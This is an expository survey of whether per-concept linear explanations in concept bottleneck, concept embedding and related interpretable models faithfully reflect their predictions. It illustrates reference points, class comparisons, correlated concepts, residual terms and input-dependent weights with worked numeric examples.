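# Faithfulness of per-concept linear explanations in concept bottleneck and concept embedding models

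## Concept models and what a faithful explanation is

A concept model classifies an input in two stages. It first assigns a number to each property in a list, using properties that people have words for, such as "has a red wing" or "shows a bone spur". It then computes the class, such as the bird species or the grade of arthritis, from those numbers. An ordinary image classifier also computes intermediate numbers, but there are thousands of them and nobody has named them. The second stage of a concept model is often only a weighted sum, so a user can see from its terms which properties counted for the answer and which counted against it.

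An explanation made of those terms is faithful if they show how the model arrived at its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the word for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process". For concept models, we can ask more concretely whether the explanation reflects the computation that produced the prediction, which differs between architectures.

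### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form. A neural network g takes an input x and produces k concept scores, one per named concept, usually between 0 and 1. A second function f, called the head, turns these scores into a logit for each class, which is a raw score that the model then converts into a probability. The prediction is f(g(x)). The k scores are called a "bottleneck" because information about the input can reach f only through them.

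Their bird experiment uses CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as the concepts. The head is a single linear layer with 112 weights and a bias for each species. The bias is the part of the logit that doesn't depend on the concept scores. The weights and biases are the same for every photograph.

There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict the annotated concepts and f learns to predict the class from the true annotations, so f receives g's predictions only at test time. In sequential training, g is trained first, and f then learns from g's predicted scores, including the mistakes. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise the class error plus λ times the concept error. When λ is near zero, the concept labels have little effect and the result is an ordinary network.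 As λ becomes very large, the result approaches the sequential model.

Joint training was the most accurate of the three methods on CUB, misclassifying 19.9% of the test photographs, against 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training. A standard network without concepts misclassified 17.5%. Joint training also calls for the most caution because, as Koh and colleagues note, it can modify the concepts to improve the final prediction. The score for "red wing" may then include other information that helps to separate species, a problem researchers call leakage. Average concept error, which was 3.1% for the joint model and 3.4% for the other two, does not reveal this problem.

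Checking the sums in the sequential and joint bird models requires the concept logits, because the head multiplies each weight by an unbounded logit rather than the 0-to-1 probability that a user is likely to see. When Koh and colleagues connected the head to the probabilities instead, the joint model's error rose to 22.4%.

### Adding concepts to a finished network

All of this requires concept labels on the training images, which few datasets have. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) instead start from a trained network and freeze it. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of images with and without it, often from a different dataset, and compute the network's internal vector for each image. They then fit a linear boundary between the two groups and use the direction perpendicular to it as the concept vector. A new image's score for the concept is the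 length of its internal vector along that direction, up to a scaling. A sparse linear head, one with most weights at zero, predicts the class from these scores.

When there are no labelled examples, the concept vectors can come from CLIP, a vision-language model that places images and captions in one shared vector space. The concept vector for "stripes" is then CLIP's vector for the word.

Predicting classes from concept scores alone can greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% for the original network to 52.0% with 170 concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid version, which adds a second linear predictor that goes straight from the internal vector to the class. The hybrid raised accuracy to 68.0%, but the second predictor is a side channel, meaning that it lets information about the input reach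 the logit without passing through any concept score.

Label-free models don't use human concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ask GPT-3 to list features for each class, then filter the list. CLIP rates how well each remaining phrase fits each training image. On top of a frozen network, they train a linear layer with one unit per phrase, so that each unit's activation tracks CLIP's ratings, and they discard units that match their phrases too loosely. A unit's name is therefore only as accurate as CLIP's ratings for that phrase. The sparse final layer keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. On ImageNet, with about 4,500 concepts, the model reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

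### Concept embedding models

A short list of concepts may not hold enough information to distinguish the classes. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) includes a face-recognition task with 6 yes-or-no concepts and 256 classes, but six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 64 cases. Its remedy is to represent each concept by a vector, called a concept embedding, which can hold more information than the concept's score alone.

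For every concept the network computes two vectors from the image, one for the concept being present (c⁺) and one for its being absent (c⁻), each with m entries. A small scoring function takes both and returns the concept score p. The model then mixes the vectors in proportion to the score:

c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

A concept embedding model concatenates the mixed vectors of all k concepts and passes the k · m numbers to the head, which is a linear layer in the original experiments. If the model wrongly scores a concept at 0.1, an expert can correct it by setting p to 1, and the head then receives c⁺ instead of the mixture. Training includes random corrections of this kind so that the model responds to them later. But the model computes c⁺ from the image, and a correction does not change c⁺.

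Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues offer the list of scores as the explanation, but it shows only which concepts the model detected, not how much each one counted toward the prediction. The head's weights don't show this either, because there are m of them for each concept and class, whereas a bottleneck model has one. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, give the example of a vector for "yellow" that begins 2.3, 0.3, −3.5, where no single entry has a meaning. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, conclude that such a head is not interpretable even when it is a single linear layer.

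The sum of the m products for "yellow" can change sign between photographs even when the concept's score and the class weights stay the same. Suppose m is 2 and a class has the weights 2 and −1 for the "yellow" vector. In photograph A, the present-vector is (1, 0) and the absent-vector is (0, 1); in photograph B, they are swapped. The scoring function may well treat both entries alike and return 0.9 for each photograph. The mixed vectors are then (0.9, 0.1) for A and (0.1, 0.9) for B, which give totals of +1.7 and −0.7, so no single number can serve as the weight of "yellow" for this class.

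Barbiero et al. and De Santis et al. avoid this by using the embeddings only to compute a new logic rule or set of weights for each input. The model then applies that rule or those weights to the plain scores.

### What a reader takes from a bar chart

A linear explanation is usually shown as a bar chart of contributions, where each contribution is a concept's score multiplied by its weight for the class. Oikarinen and colleagues first rescale each concept's score to average 0 over the training images, then plot the largest contributions. In their chart for a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" has the longest bar. Another bar is labeled "NOT a rosy breast" because that concept has a below-average score and a negative weight, which multiply to a positive contribution.

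With scores between 0 and 1, and invented figures, the numbers behind such a chart might be these:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution (the bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red head | 0.9 | 3.0 | +2.7 |
| black back | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| long tail | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| bias | | | −1.0 |
| logit for "woodpecker" | | | +1.9 |

Someone who takes the chart at face value accepts four claims, and they need separate evidence.

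1. The sum claim: the bars and the bias add up to the logit. Here they do, to 1.9.
2. The no-bypass claim: nothing outside the named scores decided the outcome. If the −1.0 is a constant, all is well. If a network computed it from the photograph, it could reflect anything in the picture.
3. The intervention claim: changing a score would change the logit as the bar suggests. With "red head" at 0 instead of 0.9, the logit should drop by 2.7, to −0.8.
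4. The naming claim: each score measures its named concept. The 0.9 should be there because of a red head and not because of, say, a red bird feeder.

In a plain bottleneck model with a fixed linear head, the architecture guarantees the sum, no-bypass and intervention claims, provided the chart multiplies each weight by the number that the head actually received. Oikarinen and colleagues show an intervention of this sort on a picture of a strainer that their model had classified as a poke bonnet, a type of hat. They changed the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0 and the prediction became "strainer". (On their scale 0 stands for an average amount of hat, not for none.)

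Some of these guarantees fail for the other architectures. In the hybrid post-hoc model, the sum claim holds if one counts the second predictor's output as part of the bias, but the no-bypass claim fails. Its bars still predict what happens when someone edits a score. Koh and colleagues warned, though, that a side channel may carry its own evidence about the same concept, which editing the score does not change. In the concept embedding example, the intervention claim fails. The total for "yellow" in photograph A was 1.7, so a reader would expect setting the score to 0 to lower the logit by 1.7. But at a score of 0 the model uses only the absent-vector, so the total becomes −1 and the logit falls by 2.7.

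The naming claim, that a score measures the concept it is named after, remains open in every architecture. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that it can fail badly even when the other claims hold. They replace the concept vectors with random directions. If the frozen network's internal vectors occupy only m dimensions, m random scores are generally enough to recover the original vector, and the head can then apply the original classifier to it. When the scores are plain projections, both steps are linear, so a single weighted sum of the scores can do both. A chart for such a model would add up, have no bypass and respond correctly to every edit, even though the score named "red head" measured a random direction.

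### Definitions in use

Researchers mean different things by the faithfulness of concept explanations. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, prefer the term interpretability and distinguish two kinds. A model is functionally interpretable if people can follow the function that maps the concepts, and any side channel, to the class. They count linear layers, logic rules and small decision trees as functionally interpretable, and admit that this is partly subjective. A prediction is representation-interpretable if it derives only from interpretable units, which for them means the concepts.

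Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, call an explanation completely faithful if a surrogate function that receives only the explanation reproduces the model's output for every input. They want the surrogate to be as simple as possible because it represents the calculation a human reader would do. They measure its error on all classes, not only the predicted one.

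Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness for the concept layer alone: the layer is faithful if it minimises the expected error of its scores on data from the task itself, rather than on the dataset the concept vectors came from. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, also require accurate detection, but add that the scores must encode nothing beyond their intended meaning.

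| Definition | Sum | No bypass | Intervention | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debot and Marra, functional | if the head is linear in the scores | no | if the head is linear in the scores | no |
| Debot and Marra, representation | no | yes | no | assumed |
| Kumar and Ahuja | yes, with a surrogate that adds the bars and bias | no | no | no |
| Schmalwasser and colleagues | no | no | no | accuracy only |
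| Moreau and colleagues | no | no | no | accuracy and leakage |

Debot and Marra show why interpretability of function and of representation need separating, using a linear head with one extra input that carries the class label directly. The function is easy to follow, but the concepts play no part in the prediction. They regard the two vectors per concept in concept embedding models as a side channel, which seems right, but they deny these models functional interpretability because the head is a neural network. The original head was a linear layer, so by their criterion the model would arguably pass on function and fail on representation.

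The intervention claim has no separate definition. It is closest to what Koh and colleagues meant by calling their models interpretable. One can edit a concept score, see how the prediction changes, and learn, for example, that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis without a narrow joint space. They added that this concerns the model's score rather than the patient's knee.

Researchers disagree about whether concept bottleneck models need checking. Kumar and Ahuja leave them out of their study because they see no gap to measure between a model and an explanation it contains. Jacovi and Goldberg disagree about "inherently interpretable" models in general, arguing that the label is only a claim until someone verifies it. Kumar and Ahuja are right about the sum claim in a plain linear bottleneck, where the bars reproduce the output by construction. Their argument does not cover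 the naming claim. It also does not hold once a model has a side channel, because a surrogate that includes an input-dependent bias will reproduce the output perfectly even if every bar is close to zero.

Schmalwasser and colleagues' definition has a different gap. A concept layer can have the lowest error available to it and still be poor if the frozen network never represented the concept well, so someone auditing a model will also want to know the size of the error.

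### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness. They illustrate the danger of confusing the two with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong account of how the model reached it. A red head is a good reason to call a bird a red-headed woodpecker, so the chart above would look right to a birdwatcher whatever the model had computed.

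Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, though the highlighted words played no part in any prediction. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants. In the study on fraudulent emails, people working alone were right 76% of the time, people who saw the model's answer 81%, and people who also saw its detected concepts 83%; the last two did not differ significantly. On emails that the model got wrong, seeing the concepts raised accuracy from 55% to 68%. But every group that had help used the same model and the same linear head,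 so the differences between those groups reflect what people saw and how they used it.

Jacovi and Goldberg would also rather grade faithfulness than declare an explanation faithful or not, which suits a model where a side channel may decide some predictions but not others. They advise against using human-provided correct answers in the evaluation, because an explanation should be equally faithful whether the prediction is right or wrong. That advice holds for the sum, no-bypass and intervention claims, which all concern what the model computes. The naming claim is an exception, because checking whether a score follows red heads requires pictures in which somebody has marked the red heads.

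## Calculating each concept's contribution to a class score

In a bottleneck model with a fixed linear head, the logit of class i is

logit_i = b_i + Σ_j w_ij c_j

where b_i is the bias and the product of the weight w_ij and the score c_j is the contribution of concept j. The sum is exact, but a reader usually wants to know which concepts were the main reasons for the answer. The predictions alone don't settle this. It depends on the value from which one measures a score and on the class with which one compares. When concepts occur together, the weights themselves are partly arbitrary.

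### Measuring from zero or from the average

Suppose a class has a weight of 3 for "black eye", a weight of −2 for "solid belly" and a bias of 0.5. A photograph scores 0.9 and 0.1 on the two concepts, so the contributions are 2.7 and −0.2 and the logit is 3.0. But most birds have black eyes. If the average scores over the training photographs are 0.8 and 0.6, a photograph with average scores would have a logit of 0.5 + 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.7. One can then ask how much each concept contributed to the difference between 1.7 and 3.0.

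| | Measured from 0 | Measured from the average |
|---|---|---|
| baseline | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| black eye | +2.7 | +0.3 |
| solid belly | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| logit | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Measured from 0, the black eye is nearly the whole explanation. Measured from the average, the main reason is that the belly is not solid. The same works for any reference values r_j:

logit_i = (b_i + Σ_j w_ij r_j) + Σ_j w_ij (c_j − r_j)

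The two columns are equally faithful, because each bar correctly predicts how much the logit would fall if someone set the concept's score to the value the bar is measured from, either 0 or the average. The bars measured from the average also depend on the collection of photographs. In a collection where "solid belly" averages 0.1, its bar in that column would be 0.

A concept value of 0 doesn't always mean that the concept is absent. In the bird models whose heads receive concept logits, it means a probability of one half. In label-free models it means the concept's average value, so their bars already show contributions relative to the average, as in the right-hand column.

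Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, also measures concept scores relative to the training average. One chart shows which concepts contributed most when the model identified a rose-breasted grosbeak with a probability of 83%. Five of the eight largest contributions come from "NOT" concepts, those with below-average scores. The two largest are "NOT solid belly pattern" and "NOT solid breast pattern", ahead of "multi-colored breast pattern". Park concludes that the features a species lacks characterise it as much as those it has.

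That conclusion depends on the reference point. Four of the five "NOT" concepts have a score of 0.00, so their bars would nearly disappear if one measured from 0. The fifth, "NOT black bill color", has a score of 0.20, which indicates that a black bill is unlikely but possible.

The bars in this chart can also favour a different class from the one the model predicts. They add up to the model's average logit over the combinations of concepts to which it assigns some probability, but the model computes class probabilities for each combination and averages those. Suppose class A's logit is 10 higher than class B's in 40% of the combinations and 2 lower in the other 60%. Class A's logit is then 2.8 higher on average, but its average probability is only about 47%, so the model would predict B.

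### Choosing a class to compare with

Most classifiers turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(logit_i) / Σ_k exp(logit_k)

Adding the same number v_j to every class's weight for concept j changes every logit by v_j c_j. The numerator and each term of the denominator are then multiplied by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every photograph. The predictions therefore determine only the differences between the classes' weights. Unless a concept's score equals the reference value, its bar for a single class could have any length and either sign without changing the predictions.

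In the example, suppose the class above is A and a second class, B, has weights of 4 and 1 and a bias of −1. The logits are 3.0 and 2.7, which gives A a probability of 57%. Subtracting 4 from both classes' weights for "black eye" changes the logits to −0.6 and −0.9. A's probability is still 57%, but the contribution of "black eye" to A has gone from +2.7 to −0.9.

Park's chart has the same weakness because the model's head ends in a softmax. Adding the same constant to every species' weight for "solid belly pattern" could erase or reverse the grosbeak's bar for that concept without changing any prediction.

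Explaining the difference between two logits removes the effect of any term v_j shared by both classes' weights. Concept j's contribution to the choice of class A over class B is (w_Aj − w_Bj) c_j, so v_j cancels in the subtraction.

| | Class A | Class B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| black eye | +2.7 | +3.6 | −0.9 |
| solid belly | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| bias | +0.5 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| logit | 3.0 | 2.7 | +0.3 |

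Both concepts favour B, and A wins only because of its bias. This explanation still depends on the reference point. Measured from the average scores, the baseline difference is −1.1, "black eye" contributes −0.1 and "solid belly" contributes +1.5, so on this measure A wins because the solid belly is missing.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply the idea to an ordinary image classifier. They approximate the network's internal vectors as sums of ten recurring patterns per class. The patterns have no names, so a user has to interpret them by looking at image crops that show them strongly. They then divide the difference between two logits among the patterns using integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline, here zero, to the actual input. When only a linear layer follows, each pattern's contribution is its amount times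 the difference between its weights for the two classes.

Their main example compares the beagle with the English foxhound, two breeds the network often confuses. One pattern that matters a lot for "beagle" in general matters much less for this comparison, while another, also from the beagle set, clearly favours the foxhound. Visser and colleagues also split each contribution into its effects on the two logits. Several patterns raise both logits by a lot, so their effects partly cancel, which they interpret as evidence for hounds or dogs in general. More patterns favour the beagle when it is compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

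Adding the same amount to a pattern's weight for every class doesn't change the softmax probabilities or the difference between the logits, but it does change how much evidence the beagle and the foxhound appear to share. The split into two effects therefore depends on this network's weights, and another network with identical predictions could have a different split. Visser and colleagues also advise caution about the size of their scores, because the ten patterns reproduce the internal vectors only approximately, though the ranking beat a random order in deletion tests on 202 pairs of classes.

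In a bottleneck model with a fixed linear head, the contrastive sum is exact. With 200 species, each prediction allows 199 comparisons, and the runner-up is usually the natural one. A single chart can instead be made by subtracting each concept's average weight over all classes from its weight for each class, which also removes v_j. Each bar then compares a class with the average class. Some training methods center the weights this way automatically. For example, a penalty on squared weights is smallest when each concept's weights average 0 across the classes.

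The problem doesn't arise when a model gives each class its own yes-or-no probability, because that probability depends on the actual value of the class's logit. It gets worse when a network computes new weights for each input, because v_j could then differ from one input to the next.

### Concepts that occur together

Park notes that birds with a black crown usually have a black throat too. Suppose the two scores were always equal. Any two weights that add up to 4 would then give the same logit on every photograph. With both scores at 0.9, four such heads would produce these bars:

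| Weights (crown, throat) | Crown | Throat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | +1.8 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| 4, 0 | +3.6 | 0 | +3.6 |
| 0, 4 | 0 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| 7, −3 | +6.3 | −2.7 | +3.6 |

Depending on the head, the black throat is half the reason, irrelevant, the whole reason or evidence against the class. Comparing two classes doesn't help, because the differences between their weights are just as arbitrary.

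Each chart is nevertheless faithful to its own head. A head with weights of 7 and −3 does subtract from the class score for a black throat. That does not mean that black throats are evidence against the species, or that retraining would produce the same chart.

Sparsity penalties partly resolve this. The usual penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which is 4 for the first three heads and 10 for the last. It therefore rules out the last head, whose large weights partly cancel, but it doesn't distinguish between the first three or any other split of 4 into nonnegative weights. A penalty on the number of nonzero weights would keep only one concept, but it wouldn't determine which one.

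Real scores are never exactly equal, so small differences determine which concept the fitting procedure keeps. It may keep the one that predicts the class slightly better in the training set, or simply the one with the larger scale. If the throat score were always half the crown score, the throat would need a weight of 8 to contribute as much as the crown does with a weight of 4, so the penalty would be smaller if the head used the crown. Standardising the scores removes the effect of scale. Even so, a weight of zero in a sparse head doesn't show that a concept is unrelated to the class, because the head may be using a correlated concept instead.

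Setting the throat score to 0 while leaving the crown at 0.9 does distinguish the four heads, giving totals of 1.8, 3.6, 0 and 6.3. But none of the heads encountered a black crown without a black throat in training, so nothing in the data shaped their responses to it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, exclude such cases by defining a faithful explanation as one that predicts the effects of interventions of a kind that training covered.

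They also point out that equally accurate models can give contradictory explanations of the same input. They address this by fixing the list of concepts and the additive formula before training. This guarantees that the models' charts list the same concepts, but the contributions shown can still differ. For example, the four heads above share their concepts and formula but differ in the sign they assign to "black throat".

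The total for the pair is 3.6 in every row, so it is safer to report strongly correlated concepts as a group.

Park instead builds the correlations into the model. The model represents each image as a mixture of "latent classes", which are typical combinations of concepts. In one illustration, three in four people with earrings also wear a necklace, compared with one in four people without earrings, because both items are typical of someone who has dressed up. When a user corrects one concept, the model gives more weight to the latent classes that fit the correction and updates all the other concepts.

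On the bird photographs, five corrections raised accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a bottleneck model that changes only the corrected concepts. However, because correcting one concept can change others, a single bar no longer predicts the effect of a correction. If "black throat" and "black crown" each have a weight of 2, lowering "black throat" from 0.9 to 0 should lower the logit by 1.8. If the model also lowers "black crown" from 0.9 to 0.3, the logit falls by 3.0.

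### Additive bottlenecks in language models

Sums of this kind are older than bottleneck models and have always left a remainder. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a method for already trained image classifiers that approximates each class's weight vector as a combination of a few concept vectors. The method allows no negative coefficients, on the grounds that they are harder to interpret. Any part of the weight vector that the concept vectors cannot reproduce remains unexplained.

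Madsen and colleagues apply an additive bottleneck to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. The classes here are about 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that the model can output. Just before the output layer, the model represents the text at each position by a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The bottleneck splits it into three parts:

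h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from 33,732 known concepts, which the developers labelled in the training text. Each concept has a fixed vector K_i. A small network computes a score k_i between 0 and 1 for each concept from h, and k̂ is the sum of the vectors, each multiplied by its score. The second part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels. The residual ε is the remainder, h − k̂ − û.

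The output layer is linear, with a weight vector W_y for each token y, so the logit splits as well:

logit_y = Σ_i k_i (K_i · W_y) + Σ_j u_j (U_j · W_y) + ε · W_y

The product K_i · W_y is fixed after training and serves as w_ij. The final model uses only the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts at each position, so a chart has at most 160 bars and a residual.

The output layer receives h̄, which always equals the original h because ε is defined as the remainder. Replacing all the concept vectors with random ones would leave the logits unchanged, since the residual would absorb the difference. Editing a concept changes the output only if one keeps the residual at its old value, in which case the edit adds a multiple of K_i to the hidden state. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the model relies on its concepts.

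Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large residual could make the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". They randomly drop the residual during training, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so that the model learns to predict without it.

An earlier design, described by Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had no residual. It passed only k̂ + û to the output layer, so every prediction went through the concept scores. Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs on a model with roughly a billion parameters and kept the residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the model scored about 31% without the residual and 36% with it.

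Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than the exact sum because it shows that k̂ + û carries most of the information those benchmarks require. But the test kept the unknown concepts, so it doesn't show that the named ones are enough.

The main summary score has the same limitation. Madsen and colleagues add the absolute values of the known and unknown totals, then divide by the sum of the absolute values of the known, unknown and residual parts. The score averages 0.893 in the final version of the model. A logit with 0.5 from known concepts, 7.5 from unknown ones and 1 from the residual would score 0.89, although known concepts contribute very little to it. Ignoring signs can also mislead. If the known concepts contributed +5, the unknown ones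 −5 and the residual +1, the score would be 0.91, although the known and unknown contributions cancel and the logit equals the residual.

Unknown concepts can be named afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most and looks for a theme. It found concepts for British spellings, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. On the company's measure of coherence, most unknown concepts score 0.20 to 0.30 and most known ones 0.35 to 0.45, though the two groups overlap considerably.

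Guide Labs objects to methods for finding concepts in already trained models because a hidden state can be split in infinitely many ways and no ground truth favours one of them. The objection seems to apply to its own unknown concepts too. Their 101,196 vectors lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many different sets of scores can add up to the same û. As with the black crown and throat, the individual bars may be unstable even if their total is stable.

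The most useful figures for judging such a chart are the subtotals for known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual, calculated for the difference in score between the chosen token and the next-highest-scoring token. If that difference is 2.0 and the known concepts contribute 1.6 of it, they explain most of the choice. If they contribute only 0.1, nearly all of the choice is unexplained, however many sensible concept names the chart lists.

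## Weights and biases that change with the input

In a bottleneck model with a fixed linear head, two inputs with the same concept scores always get the same logits. De Santis and colleagues give an example from patients' reviews of medicines where this leads to a mistake. The model predicts whether a review is positive from two concepts, "effective" and "side effects". One patient reports that a drug worked and had a side effect, but adds that most other medications cause it too. Because side effects usually go with bad reviews, a fixed head gives that concept a large negative weight and wrongly classifies this review as negative.

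A model can avoid the mistake if a network computes the weights separately for each text. In an invented example, "side effects" might have a weight of −0.3 in this review and −3.0 in one that describes two weeks of stomach cramps. If both reviews score 1 on both concepts and "effective" has a weight of 2.0, the logits for "positive" are 1.7 and −1.0. The contributions in each chart still sum exactly to the logit, but the difference between the two predictions comes entirely from the weights, and neither chart shows what determined them.

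### Self-explaining neural networks

The idea is older than concept bottleneck models. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from linear regression and replace its fixed coefficients with the output of a network:

f(x) = Σ_j θ_j(x) h_j(x)

Here h_j(x) is the score of concept j and θ_j(x) is its weight for this input. The formulas omit the bias. The concepts have no names in advance. The model learns them by compressing the input and reconstructing it, and a user interprets each one by looking at the training examples that activate it most.

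Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints this model is "surely no more interpretable" than any deep network. Their constraint is stability. Around each input x₀ there should be a neighbourhood in which

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

for some number L. The weights may change only in proportion to the concept scores, so inputs in this neighbourhood with the same scores as x₀ must also have the same weights.

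This condition is hard to impose directly, so they add a penalty to the training loss:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J(x)‖

The first term measures how the output responds to small changes in the input. The matrix J(x) describes how the concept scores respond to those changes, so the second term is how the output would respond if the weights stayed fixed. By the product rule, the difference between the two terms is Σ_j h_j(x) ∇θ_j(x), the part of the response due to changing weights. When the penalty is near zero, the model behaves like a linear model with fixed weights, at least for small changes in the input.

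On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the model classified 99.1% of the test images correctly without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. The penalty changed the explanations much more than the accuracy. Without it, slightly altered copies of the same digit could get contradictory explanations, and even a weak penalty made the explanations more consistent.

Weights that are stable in a small neighbourhood can still determine most of the prediction. Suppose one concept has a score of 0.8 on every image, and its weight for the class "seven" is 2.5 on all sevens and −2.5 on all other digits. The weight changes only at the border between the two groups, so the penalty is zero almost everywhere. But the prediction depends entirely on the network that computes the weight, because the concept score is the same for every image.

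NIPS accepted *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), but one of its reviewers made a similar objection, writing that computing the coefficients with a neural network "just moves the uninterpretability" and that the stability condition covers only a very small region around each input.

The condition also compares changes in the weights with changes in the scores, so it doesn't limit how quickly the scores change. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) exploits this by altering inputs so that the explanation changes considerably while the prediction stays the same.

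Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested faithfulness by setting one coefficient at a time to 0 and comparing the drop in the predicted probability with the coefficient's original value. This test is too easy for a model of this form, because setting only θ_j to 0 lowers the output by exactly θ_j h_j, regardless of how the network computed θ_j.

### LICEM

De Santis and colleagues apply input-dependent weights to named concepts in their linearly interpretable concept embedding model, or LICEM. Write c_j for the score of concept j and e_j for its embedding. The logit of class i is

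logit_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j + b_i

w_ij = ρ_i(e_j)

b_i = β_i(e_1, …, e_m)

The network ρ receives one concept's embedding and returns that concept's weight for every class. The network β receives the embeddings of all m concepts and returns a bias for every class. The bias lets the model predict a class when every concept score is 0, since all the logits would otherwise be 0.

The training loss has four terms:

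loss = concept error + λ_y · class error + λ_w ‖w‖₁ + λ_b ‖b‖₂

The L1 penalty, ‖w‖₁, is the usual sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute weights. The L2 penalty, ‖b‖₂, is the length of the bias vector, and De Santis and colleagues include it to keep the model from relying too much on the bias. LICEM has no stability penalty, so it is close to the unconstrained model that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warned about, though its concepts have names and its training penalizes large weights and biases.

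That incentive is weak because De Santis and colleagues set λ_y to 0.5 but both λ_w and λ_b to 0.000001. In a yes-or-no task, raising the correct class's logit from 0 to 2.0 reduces the weighted class error by about 0.28, whereas a bias of 2.0 adds only 0.000002 to the loss. The penalties can therefore influence which solution the model learns when several predict about equally well, but they can hardly stop it from using a bias that improves its predictions.

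An earlier version, described in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024), instead bounds the weights between −1 and 1 and the biases between 0 and 1. Its loss contains only the concept and class errors. Even within these bounds, the biases alone can determine the predicted class. If every weight is 0, a bias of 1 for any one class and 0 for the others selects that class.

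De Santis and colleagues propose a chart for LICEM that plots the products w_ij c_j for the predicted class but omits the bias. A user who sees only this chart can't tell how much of the logit the products account for.

### Any classifier fits the equation

Any classifier, however opaque, has exactly the form of LICEM's equation if every weight is 0 and the bias for class i is the classifier's own logit, F_i(x). The terms of its explanations then add up exactly to the logit.

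The same logit can also come from the weights. Suppose it is 2.0 and the two concept scores are 0.8 and 0.5:

| Weights | Bias | First contribution | Second contribution | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2.5, 0 | 0 | +2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1, 2.4 | 0 | +0.8 | +1.2 | 2.0 |

One chart shows the concepts playing no part, another shows the first concept as the only reason, and the third shows the second concept mattering more than the first. The sum is exact in all three, so exactness is no evidence that the concepts in a chart are the reasons for the prediction.

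The argument requires that the networks that compute the weights and biases receive enough information about the input to determine F_i(x), and that they are flexible enough to compute it. If the bias is 0, at least one concept score must also be nonzero. A fixed linear head does not meet the first condition because its weights are the same for every input.

LICEM meets the conditions at least in part. Its bias network receives every embedding. Each weight depends on only one embedding, but that embedding can hold information about more than its own concept. The model computes all the embeddings from one encoding of the whole text, and training adjusts them to improve the class predictions. Nothing in the loss keeps information about the rest of the review out of the embedding for "side effects".

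A trained LICEM may still use its concepts. The three rows are also different models, because their logits become 2.0, 0 and 1.2 if the first score falls to 0 and the weights stay fixed. But the class error depends only on the logit, so it is the same for all three rows at the original scores. De Santis and colleagues randomly replace predicted concept scores with the true ones while training their embedding-based models. This doesn't rule out the first row, because a model with no contributions gives the same correct answer whichever scores it receives.

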